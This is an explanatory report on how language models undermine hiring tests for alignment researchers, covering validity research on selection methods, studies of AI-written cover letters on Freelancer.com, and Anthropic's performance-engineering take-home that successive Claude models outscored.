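# Assessing the skill of alignment researchers when language models can complete the assessment

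## What a hiring test has to do, and how research skill was tested before language models

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and report the results. Their employers have mostly chosen both groups the way a software company chooses engineers, with a written application, a coding test, a take-home task and a series of interviews. Language models, which produce text and computer code on request, can now complete much of that work. A good submission is therefore weaker evidence of the applicant's skill than it used to be. How much weaker depends on what the tests measured before and how well they measured it.

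### The work and the skills behind it

Alignment work ranges from engineering to philosophy. When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advertised for two alignment teams in May 2022, its list of current projects included tools for understanding how language models work internally, small demonstrations of models that learn the wrong goal, and a study of arguments about how hard alignment is. The work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, is closer to pure mathematics. Its theorists look for training methods that would lead a model to report its internal beliefs honestly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, says on its *Careers* page that it measures what they can do autonomously, studies whether they can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments.

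For testing purposes, research skill consists of technical execution, research taste, and the ability to find errors in one's own and others' work. Technical execution means writing the code, running the experiment or proving the lemma. As a rough threshold for its research engineers, DeepMind said that someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth an interview.

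Research taste is judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and which results to believe. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a widely read careers guide, Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022) put most weight on taste in theoretical work and pointed out that theorists get little feedback from reality. A bad idea usually produces a bad result when tested in an experiment, but a theorist may develop it into a long and plausible document.

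Skill at finding errors is harder to see from outside, because a researcher who has it produces fewer results. A bug in a test can produce either an alarming or a reassuring finding about a model. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* page asks for people who stay open to alternative explanations and do not fit the evidence to a conclusion they prefer. Some interview formats aim to test this skill directly. *Alternative interview formats*, part of an online guide to machine-learning interviews, describes one in which the candidate has to repair a faulty program, possibly a faulty model.

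One person does not always have all three skills. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, answering questions about the 2022 advertisement, said he could imagine hiring someone who did only okay on the machine-learning interview and rather badly on the coding interview, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning. An employer that screened only on coding would reject such a candidate at the first step.

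### The hiring sequence up to 2023

Marius Hobbhahn applied for several alignment jobs in 2022, reached the final stages more than once and got no offer. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and ran between 70 and 100 interviews in 2023. His *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) describes how employers assessed candidates. An employer first read the CV and application, then held a screening call. Technical interviews followed, some with general coding and mathematics questions and others with problems the organisation had met in its own work. In a research interview, staff asked the candidate about past projects, and a manager sometimes held a final conversation. By the end, the employer had a CV and three to ten hours of interviews on which to base a decision.

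DeepMind's version had four phases: a chat with a recruiter, a technical quiz with a coding interview, research interviews, and an interview about culture. The application form had a separate question asking why the candidate wanted to work on alignment. Shah explained that without it, he could not tell whether applicants had no interest in alignment or had not bothered to explain it. In the interviews, staff might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to interfere with it. This question has no correct answer, and the interviewers wanted to watch the candidate reason about a confusing, badly specified problem of the kind that DeepMind thinks comes up all the time in alignment research.

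Smaller organisations relied more on work samples, tests in which the candidate does part of the job or something close to it. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a logician describes applying in 2019 for an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. The process consisted of an easy online quiz, two one-hour calls (the second technical), a programming problem with a limit of fourteen hours over two days, and a residential workshop. The institute paid for the programming days, and two hours' pay was more than a French doctoral student earned in a day. It rejected the applicant half a week after the workshop, and the applicant never learned which step decided the outcome. The applicant also found it awkward to do exercises about honest feelings in front of a possible employer.

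The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed the order of its hiring steps as it grew. In December 2021, its *ARC is hiring* described interviews followed by a day-long paid work sample, with a longer trial where possible. By June 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* put a take-home first, meaning a work sample or test done unsupervised and usually with a time limit. It consisted of three hours of mathematics and computer science puzzles, and was followed by a phone call and a day on site. Most successful candidates would then come as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to keep about half of them. A reader who asked how hard the puzzles were was told that they were generally easier than olympiad problems, that ARC cared about research ability and not about solving self-contained problems under time pressure, and that "assessing research ability is unfortunately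 very hard".

References come up less often in these accounts. In *I failed my Anthropic interview*, a pseudonymous applicant for a research fellowship at Anthropic (Fail. Learn. Repeat., 2025) thought it unusual that the company asked for former colleagues to contact. That account is later than the others, and it is weak evidence for what employers did before 2023.

None of these tests was immune to outside help. *Alternative interview formats* reports that candidates had passed around a leaked list of questions from an earlier DeepMind quiz, and it assumes that people will look up solutions to a take-home. The safeguard was that candidates then had to defend every choice in person. Hobbhahn was confident in this safeguard because, in his experience, a well-posed question quickly reveals the limits of someone's expertise, and it is very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for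 an hour without being one.

He also thought the process mostly chose the right people, his own rejections included. Neel Nanda, who selects research fellows partly by a ten-hour task, replied that at least the first step was very noisy. Nanda had accepted many candidates who looked mediocre on paper and rejected others who looked strong. Both men are experienced judges, but an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done in the job, so establishing how good a test is requires a numerical measure as well as impressions like these.

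### Validity, and why the old figures were too high

The validity of a hiring test is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the score carries no information about performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The benefit of a given validity depends on the selection ratio, the share of applicants the employer hires, so an employer that must hire nearly everyone gains little even from a test with high validity.

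Validity is hard to measure because of range restriction. Suppose a company tests 200 applicants, hires the twenty with the highest scores, and compares those scores with job performance a year later. The twenty scores differ so little that their correlation with performance comes out lower than it would have among all 200 applicants. Psychologists correct for this with a standard formula, *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)), where *r* is the correlation among the people hired and *U* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired.

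For two decades, validity figures usually came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which applied such corrections throughout. Paul Sackett, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and three co-authors re-examined the underlying research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They found that the field had been correcting far too much, and admitted that they had used and taught the faulty approach themselves. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the old and new estimates.

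| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues | Value that nine settings in ten exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Tests of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Some of the change comes from newer data, but much of it comes from a mismatch between two kinds of study. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job. Researchers can normally learn how widely applicants' scores vary only from predictive studies, so the correction factors came from those. Meta-analysts then applied them to all the studies, about 80% of which were concurrent.

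The employees in a concurrent study were hired by some other method, perhaps an interview, which narrows the spread of their scores on the new test only to the extent that the two are correlated. Sackett and colleagues calculated that hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself shrinks the spread of scores to 0.60 of its former size. Hiring them on something else that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less leaves the spread at 0.90 or more, unless the employer hires fewer than about one in ten applicants. With those values, the correction formula raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 in the first case and to at most 0.28 in the second. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating the restriction.

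The figure for cognitive tests has since fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a figure of 0.22. The earlier data were at least fifty years old and came largely from manufacturing.

Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, objected that the new ranking compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones, so a gap between two methods may come from the corrections rather than the methods. They also criticized comparing a format, such as the interview, with a trait, such as cognitive ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of these objections are unrelated to the decision to leave doubtful cases uncorrected.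 The first objection does seem to be some reason not to read much into the difference between 0.42 and 0.33, but it does not justify the old practice of applying one large correction to every study.

For an organisation hiring researchers, the spread in validity matters as much as the average. Structured interviews rank first in the table, but their validity falls below 0.18 in one setting in ten and exceeds 0.66 in another one in ten. The averages also come from many occupations and concern overall job performance, so the validity of a research skill test could be almost anywhere in that range. Methods tied to the particular job did better than general measures of ability or personality, which is somewhat reassuring about the field's habits. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of 0.47 across composites of one to five common methods, close to the 0.51 that the old figures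 would have given. A sequence of form, task and interviews can therefore predict performance a good deal better than any one of its steps.

### What a given validity buys

An organisation that chooses 120 people from 2,200 applicants has a selection ratio of 5.5%. This is about the scale of the MATS fellowship, a training programme for alignment researchers. If scores follow a normal distribution and the organisation takes the highest scorers, the cutoff is 1.6 standard deviations above the applicants' mean score, and those chosen score on average about 2.0 standard deviations above that mean.

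Their expected skill is that mean score multiplied by the validity. At a validity of 0.5, it is 1.0 standard deviation above the average applicant, or the 84th percentile of the pool. At 0.3, it is 0.6, or the 73rd percentile. Recruiting more applicants is a poor substitute for improving the test. To reach 1.0 with a validity of 0.3, the organisation would need a mean score of 3.3 among those it chose, which would require more than 100,000 applicants for the same 120 places.

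The calculation assumes that skill rises linearly with score, that the organisation selects on score alone, and that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. It also treats skill and later performance as the same thing, and assumes that the validity figure holds for these applicants.

That last assumption is difficult to check using only the people who were chosen. The spread of scores among those 120 people is only 0.38 of the spread among applicants. The correction formula, applied in reverse, implies that a test with a true validity of 0.5 would show a correlation of about 0.21 within the group, and one with a true validity of 0.3 would show about 0.12. With 120 people, chance alone moves these correlations by about 0.09 in either direction. An organisation that compared its fellows' admission scores with their later work could easily conclude that a useful test was worthless, or fail to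 notice that a good one had deteriorated.

### How a language model weakens a test

A language model can weaken a test in three ways: it removes the effort the test required, it raises low scores to the model's level, and it changes which skill the test measures.

The effort behind an application used to be evidence about the applicant. Hobbhahn compared two imaginary candidates with similar training and equally good ideas, one of whom had also finished a three-month project and published the code. He thought the project showed productivity and endurance as well as technical skill, and that it suggested the candidate liked the work enough to continue. DeepMind's question about motives also relied on effort to a small extent, since an applicant without much interest was unlikely to write a thoughtful answer. When a model can draft the answer in a minute, or much of the code in an afternoon,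 an applicant with little interest can submit the same work as a committed one.

In the worked example, suppose that every applicant who would score below the model submits the model's answer instead. As long as the model scores below the cutoff of 1.6 standard deviations, the same 120 people are selected, and the employer may notice only that the average submission has improved. If the model reaches 2.0, about 50 applicants still beat it, but the other 2,150 are tied, and the employer has to fill the remaining 70 places from among them more or less at random. The mean score that the 120 people chosen would have earned unaided falls from 2.0 to just under 1.0, and at a validity of 0.5 their expected skill falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. Real applicants would not all use the model, or use it equally well, so the fall would be less abrupt, but a test can still appear to work through several generations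 of models and then lose half its value with the next one.

Language models can change which skills a test measures without making the test worse. A programmer who works with a model spends less time writing code and more time deciding what to ask for and checking the output, so a take-home completed this way measures those skills, whether or not the employer intended it to. Some employers want these skills; Apollo Research, for example, now lists fluent daily use of AI tools and coding agents among the qualities it looks for. Checking a model's output is also similar to finding errors in code, which the older coding tests mostly did not measure. But the validity figures for work samples come from people working without such help, so an employer that lets candidates use a model, or cannot stop them from using one, has to find out again what its scores predict.

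## Written applications: cover letters on Freelancer.com

Economists have measured how language models affect written applications most closely on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where freelancers bid on small jobs with a price and a short letter. The economist Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there receives about 60 applications within a few minutes, so even a little information beyond the price is very useful.

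### Why a letter can be informative

Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, which economists have mostly applied to education, explains how employers can learn from something they do not value in itself. Suppose a job would earn a freelancer a profit of $100, and a letter tailored to the job raises the chance of getting it from 2% to 8%. The tailored letter is then worth $6 to whoever sends it. An able programmer understands the job post at once and can write the letter in $3 worth of time. A weak programmer has to work out what the employer wants, which takes $10 worth of time, and so sends a generic letter instead. Employers who favour tailored letters therefore get better programmers and have good reason to keep favouring them.

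The employer can learn from the letter only because writing it costs one programmer more than the other. If it cost both of them $3, both would write it, and if it cost both $10, neither would, so the employer would learn nothing in either case. A language model brings the cost close to zero for both, so everyone can send a tailored letter, and employers who notice this start to ignore tailoring.

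### What tailoring was worth before ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether cover letters on Freelancer.com worked this way. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications those jobs received from 212,000 freelancers. They split the data at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023, the platform added its own writing tool, which generates a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile in one click. Only subscribers above a certain level can use the tool, and employers cannot see who used it.

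To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model give each letter 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, concerned engagement with the particular job, such as evidence that the freelancer had read the post and understood its goal. A freelancer who had copied more than 96% of the letter from an earlier one got no points on these five. The other four criteria concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Galdin and Silbert rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

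The measure of effort was the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and their application. It was available for about 70% of applications and averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The letters averaged 89 words.

Employers valued tailoring in this earlier period. Among the applications that an employer had probably looked at, one standard deviation more tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. The value came from engagement with the job, and Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that employers would pay more for the general qualities alone.

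Tailoring was also informative to employers. The same freelancer wrote a more tailored letter when spending more time on it, and among the people hired, those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for time spent, the link between tailoring and good ratings shrank by 41%. This fits Spence's argument, since much of a letter's value came from the effort it revealed.

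However, the published figures imply only a weak correlation, about 0.11, between tailoring a cover letter and completing the job with a five-star rating. Work samples and structured interviews correlate much more strongly with job performance. The comparison is a little unfair because a yes-or-no rating is a crude measure of performance, and because the figure covers only people who got the job, so range restriction lowers it.

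### What changed afterwards

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, 0 to 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in score when a freelancer doubles the time spent | +0.43 | +0.35 without the platform's tool, −0.24 with it |
| Higher chance of a five-star completion per extra point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | none |

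Letters written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, just below the range of 12 to 18 that gave applicants the best chance of a job before ChatGPT was released. Employers began giving tailoring less weight soon after that release, and gave it even less once the platform introduced its tool. Letters varied more in score than before, but their scores no longer predicted who would do the job well. Although the estimate for the later period is based on only 1,659 hired freelancers, it is precise enough to rule out a link between score and performance as strong as the earlier one.

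The time a freelancer spent on the application still predicted a good rating almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a separate study of the same platform, is consistent with this. Freelancers submitted over three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. When a freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. This correlation may not be causal, because freelancers may take more care over jobs that suit them.

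### A simulated market without informative letters

Galdin and Silbert could not directly observe the ability of freelancers hired after 2022, so they used a model to estimate the effect of losing the signal. In the model, each freelancer knows their own ability and their cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. An effort of *e* costs *e*² / (2 exp(*a*)) to someone of ability *a*, so the same effort costs an abler freelancer less, as Spence's argument requires. How well the letter is tailored depends on effort and chance. The employer sees the bid, the letter and some facts about the freelancer, including reputation and country. The employer estimates each freelancer's ability from the letter and those facts, then hires the one who offers the best value, or nobody.

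They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT. First they worked out how much each freelancer's chance of getting the job would have risen with extra effort. They then used the time the freelancer actually spent to infer how easy the effort must have been for that person, and hence the person's ability. Finally they removed the letters from the model, so that freelancers chose only a bid and employers assumed that each freelancer had the average ability of people with the same visible characteristics.

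In this simulated market, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than they did when letters were informative, and freelancers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that the visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers can infer little about ability without the letters. Another is that abler freelancers tend to have slightly higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), so they lose out when freelancers compete on price. Hiring falls most, by 24%, for those with both high ability and high costs. Average winning bids drop by 5%. Freelancers as a group are 4% worse off, while employers gain slightly because lower prices make up for hiring less able freelancers.

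The 19% and 14% therefore describe a simulated market where letters carry no information and everything else is as it was before ChatGPT. No one has observed these changes in real hiring. Employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight, and real employers can respond by adding a test or a longer conversation, which the simulation does not allow. The results also depend on the meaning of "ability". Its correlation with tailoring in the model is 0.55, five times the correlation with good ratings calculated above, but the model infers ability from effort and so partly assumes the connection.

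The real market is only a loose check on these predictions. Winning bids fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, as in the simulation, but bids in general fell by 4%, so the change may have had little to do with cover letters.

### Why unaided letters lost value too

Cui and colleagues, who revised their study in November 2026, looked more closely at the arrival of the platform's tool. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the job post, and compared freelancers whose subscriptions included the tool with those whose subscriptions did not. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Weak writers gained most, and the effect of having access was about half as large for freelancers whose earlier letters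 were one standard deviation more tailored than average.

After the tool launched, the relation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer opens with an applicant) weakened by 52%, and the relation between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The tool wrote only 17% of the letters, but the relation with callbacks also weakened for letters written without it, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than newcomers.

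In the September 2025 version of the study, Cui and colleagues used a small model to show how unaided letters can suffer. The quality of a letter, *h*, equals the freelancer's productivity *q* plus random noise, and the tool adds a fixed amount *A* for those who have it. An employer who sees only the letter should estimate productivity as

*μ* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*h* − *μ* − *A g*(*h*)).

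Here *μ* and *τ*² are the mean and variance of productivity, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *g*(*h*) is the probability that a letter of quality *h* had help. The employer cannot tell which letters had help, so it marks each one down by *A g*(*h*). Better letters are more likely to have had help, so they are marked down more, and the productivity an employer should expect rises less steeply with letter quality.

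In this model, if every applicant used the tool, *g* would be 1, the employer would subtract the same amount from everyone, and letters would be as informative as they were before. In Spence's argument, letters are least informative when everyone can write them without effort. The model treats the tool as adding a fixed amount to what the applicant would have written, while in Spence's argument the tool replaces the applicant's effort.

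The evidence favours replacement. The tool did not help weak and strong writers equally, as a fixed addition would have. A fixed addition would also have had too small an effect. If 17% of letters gained 1.31 standard deviations, the slope between letter quality and productivity would fall by about 19%, but Cui and colleagues measured a 52% fall for callbacks. Some of the gap may come from freelancers who used ChatGPT directly, which the platform cannot detect.

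Employers turned instead to the platform's reputation score, which became 22% more strongly associated with callbacks. Bids, wages and the shares of jobs that led to interviews, hires and completed work stayed about the same, and Cui and colleagues suggest that past reviews partly replaced the letters. Galdin and Silbert's results suggest that reputation is a poor replacement, because it is a weak signal of ability in their model. The stable totals don't settle the disagreement, because even in the simulated market the share of jobs filled falls by less than 2% while the mix of people hired changes a great deal.

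### Whether better letters bring more interviews

Subscribers to Freelancer.com differ from other freelancers in more than their access to the tool, so an experiment is a cleaner test of how model help affects applicants. In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (*Labor Market Signals*) asked 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5 after a ten-minute guide to writing prompts, and the others had no access to language models. Two recruiters from that company graded each letter without knowing that there were two groups.

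Letters from the ChatGPT group scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters improved most, but recruiters were not significantly more likely to offer these students an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT improved introductions and closings, while recruiters' decisions depended most on the applicant's motivation and on clarity. Students often asked for help with the passage about their motivation, but its grade did not improve significantly. ChatGPT cut language errors by nearly 40%, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

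The experiment is too small to show that help makes no difference to interviews. Its estimate is compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of a better interview rating to odds twice as high. The free ChatGPT of early 2024 was also much weaker than current models, so its failure to write convincingly about motivation is probably weak evidence about applications sent in 2026.

In 2025 Cui and colleagues reported that using Freelancer.com's cover letter tool raised the chance of a callback by about half. They now call their evidence only suggestive, because fairly small differences in trend between subscribers and others could have produced the result. But both research groups found that help from a language model raises weak letters towards the level of strong ones, which is enough to make a letter less informative even if no individual applicant benefits.

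### Whether readers can recognise AI-written letters

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues gave 401 recruiters some of the students' letters, and the recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which applicants had had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had had access, the recruiters' average ratings did not change, but they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted the study, *Labor market signals*, in February 2026.

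In a study of personal statements for medical residency, raters identified AI-written statements with 59% accuracy. Guessing would score 50% if half the statements came from a model. If the raters were equally accurate with both kinds of statement, an employer who was as accurate as they were and rejected every statement they judged to be AI-written would turn away about four in ten of the applicants who had written their own.

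The larger discount for tool-written letters on Freelancer.com suggests that some employers could recognise them. This does not necessarily contradict the Dutch result, because the Freelancer.com employers saw dozens of letters for the same job, many from a single tool and barely edited, which would have made a common style easier to spot. Students who spend an hour reworking a draft leave fewer signs of the tool. Some fellowship programmes have tried detection software on their applications, which raises separate questions that come up with the MATS fellowship.

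### From coding contracts to research posts

The basic mechanism should also apply to applications for research posts, including questions about applicants' motives, such as those DeepMind asks. Recruiters are unlikely to reliably tell when a model wrote an answer, and applicants who write their own will probably lose some credit too.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The letters in Galdin and Silbert's study took a minute or two to write and showed little more than that the applicant had read the post. A research application may include a project proposal, which an expert can judge on its merits. Before language models, a weak applicant could not have produced a good proposal just by spending longer on it. Free text generation therefore makes proposals less useful for assessment only when a model's research ideas are as good as an able applicant's, which is harder to achieve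 than a polite and relevant letter.

The simulated 19% and 14% should not be carried over to research hiring, because they depend on freelancers competing on price, and applicants for research posts mostly do not bid against each other on salary. For the same reason, the simulated result for employers understates what a safety team could lose. Employers on Freelancer.com break even in the simulation because they pay less for weaker work, but a safety team that hires a weaker researcher at its usual salary makes no such saving.

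Research employers also see applicants' papers and code, get the names of former colleagues, and interview those who pass the first screen for several hours. Losing the cover letter as a signal should therefore matter less for an established researcher. This other evidence is more like the past reviews on Freelancer.com than the letters there, although models can now help produce papers and code too. References are harder to fake because a former colleague has to be willing to answer questions.

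Newcomers are worse off because employers on Freelancer.com put more weight on reputation, which favoured people who already had one. Cui and colleagues expect more harmful effects in markets where applicants have less of a record, and alignment programmes recruit many such applicants. These programmes may also get more applications. Freelancer.com limits how many each person can send in a month, and Cui and colleagues saw no large increase during 2023, but the average number per job still rose from 29 to 63 over the longer period Galdin and Silbert studied. An organisation with twice as many forms to read, which learns less from each, has to rely more on the tasks it sets.

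## A take-home test that models kept beating: Anthropic's performance engineering task

An employer that learns little from application letters can set candidates a task and score the result. Anthropic has used a take-home test since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips behind AI systems. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume describes how successive versions of Claude, Anthropic's own language model, forced him to redesign the test twice. The test measures technical execution, which alignment employers also want, although performance engineering is not alignment research. Few employers have described in such detail how a take-home test became less useful.

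### A test on an imaginary chip

In November 2023 Anthropic was spending much more on chips than before and had too few performance engineers. Hume asked people on Twitter to email the company, and so many promising candidates replied that it could not interview them all in the usual way. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test to identify the best of them.

Candidates receive a working but slow program and make it faster. The program runs on Hume's software simulation of an imaginary accelerator, a chip that does many similar calculations at once. The score is the number of clock cycles the simulated chip takes to finish, so lower is better. In each cycle the chip can start several instructions, and some instructions handle eight numbers together, but the starting program uses almost none of this capacity. Candidates speed it up by finding work that can happen at the same time and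 fitting it into the same cycles. The original version also contained a bug that candidates had to find first.

*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an engineer's analysis of the published task, explains where the difficulty lies. The program moves 256 inputs through a tree in 16 rounds, and each input needs one value from memory per round, for a total of 4,096. The chip can fetch two values per cycle, so the obvious approach takes at least 2,048 cycles. Near the top of the tree, however, each input needs one of only a few possible values. A candidate who notices this can load those values once and select the right one by calculation, which saves fetches but adds work for other parts of the chip. A program that balances fetching and calculation well in nearly every cycle can finish in under 1,000 cycles.

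Hume wanted the task to resemble the job, require no specialist knowledge and be fun. He also wanted it to offer many chances to show skill, so that a score would not depend on a single insight, and to have enough depth that even strong candidates would not finish. Candidates had four hours in their own editor, enough time to understand the program and build debugging tools, which a 50-minute interview does not allow. Anthropic usually asks candidates to do take-homes without AI, but Hume allowed it here. He expected a long problem to be hard for a model to complete, so candidates who used AI would still have to show their own skill.

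### Evidence that the scores predicted good work

About 1,000 candidates took the test in its first year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. Hume calls the test predictive, mainly because of one early candidate who scored far above everyone else. This person joined in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little evidence of their skill besides their test result.

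These are anecdotes. Hume doesn't report how scores correlated with later performance, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done. Even a careful analysis of the people hired would settle little, because range restriction and the small sample would hide much of any relationship. The new graduates are probably better evidence, because Anthropic might well have turned them down without the test.

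### How three models changed the test

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run programs. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit.

The test was easy to fix because the problem was much deeper than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume started the new version where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. He added features to the simulated chip and removed a part of the task that Claude had already solved. He also cut the limit to two hours, because finding a free half-day was delaying candidates by weeks. The two-hour version put more weight on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code.

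The test worked for several months. Then an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it had concluded, as most humans do, that memory speed ruled out further progress. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick for getting further. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human score, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

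This session somewhat overstates what delegation alone would have achieved, because an ordinary candidate would not have known what cycle count to ask for. However, Hume also tested Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own software, which lets a model work on a problem at length, and confirmed that it could beat humans in two hours. Anthropic (2026) published the original task in January for anyone to try, along with the results below for the two-hour version. The starting program in that version took 18,532 cycles.

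| Clock cycles | Result |
|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 after many hours in the testing software |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 after two hours in the testing software |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 after many more than two hours |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 after eleven and a half hours |
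| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 after many hours in improved testing software |

Opus 4's result is just above the 2,048 cycles that the obvious approach requires. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that repeatedly altered its best programs, and reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3. Two more hours barely improved the score. Both models had probably failed to replace enough of the memory fetches. If so, much of the difference between a good score and an excellent one depended on a single idea, and Hume had set out to avoid that kind of dependence.

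Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, put the result more strongly, saying that the model had scored higher within two hours than any human candidate ever. According to a footnote, this score came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them, and the model matched the best-ever candidate when it had no time limit. But the notes Anthropic published with the task describe the best human solution as substantially better than any in the table. The footnote and the notes are compatible only if the footnote means the best candidate within two hours.

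### When the model's score replaces the candidate's

Suppose a candidate would score *h* and the model would score *m* working alone, with higher numbers now meaning better work. A candidate who can submit either program scores max(*h*, *m*). Everyone below the model's level gets *m*, so the employer cannot distinguish someone who nearly matched the model from someone who could not start. If a share *q* of candidates is below the model's level, two candidates picked at random are both in that group with probability *q*². The test can therefore rank only 1 − *q*² of all pairs.

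The table below shows this calculation for 1,000 candidates whose unaided scores follow a normal distribution. The last two columns give the selected candidates' average unaided score, in standard deviations above the mean, when the employer chooses at random among tied candidates.

| Model's level among candidates | Candidates who tie | Pairs the test can rank | Average of 50 selected | Average of 100 selected |
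|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 100% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 50th percentile | 500 | 75% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 95th percentile | 950 | 10% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 100th percentile | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Hume gives no exact percentiles, but these levels roughly match Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 on the four-hour test and Opus 4.5 on the two-hour test. An employer that needs 50 people loses nothing until the model passes the 95th percentile, but the benefit then falls quickly. At the 99th percentile, only ten candidates beat the model, so the employer fills the other 40 places at random and the average drops to about 0.5. An employer that needs 100 people has already lost nearly half the benefit at the 95th percentile.

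The formula also explains why a test may attract people who would otherwise never have attempted it. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* is an account by someone who at first did not understand the terms in the published task and would normally have closed the page. But the stated goal was to beat an AI, so the writer reasoned that models must know how to do such problems and tried prompting a chatbot.

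Two candidates who both left everything to the model could still get clearly different scores, since Opus 4.5's two-hour results were 1,790 cycles in one setting and 1,579 in another. An employer might wrongly attribute that difference to skill when it came from better software or a luckier run.

The formula also doesn't account for a person and a model working together. A candidate who improves on the model's program scores higher than either would alone, and the test then measures that improvement. Hume had hoped for this when he allowed AI, and the best two-hour human result shows that a candidate could do it with Claude 4.

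### The options Hume weighed

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce. He also thought people should be able to distinguish themselves on a test that allowed AI, since they still did vital work at Anthropic with AI available.

Enforcing a ban on models matters more as models improve. Suppose 980 of 1,000 candidates obey the ban and the other twenty delegate the task to a model that outperforms every candidate. Those twenty take the top twenty places, and if the employer makes fifty offers, they get 40% of them. If the model performed only at the 50th percentile, none of the twenty would reach the top fifty by cheating.

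Other colleagues wanted to pass only candidates who did substantially better than Claude Code on its own. Hume worried that Claude worked too fast for candidates to keep up. People typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so someone trying to direct Claude would always be learning what it had already done, and the best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch.

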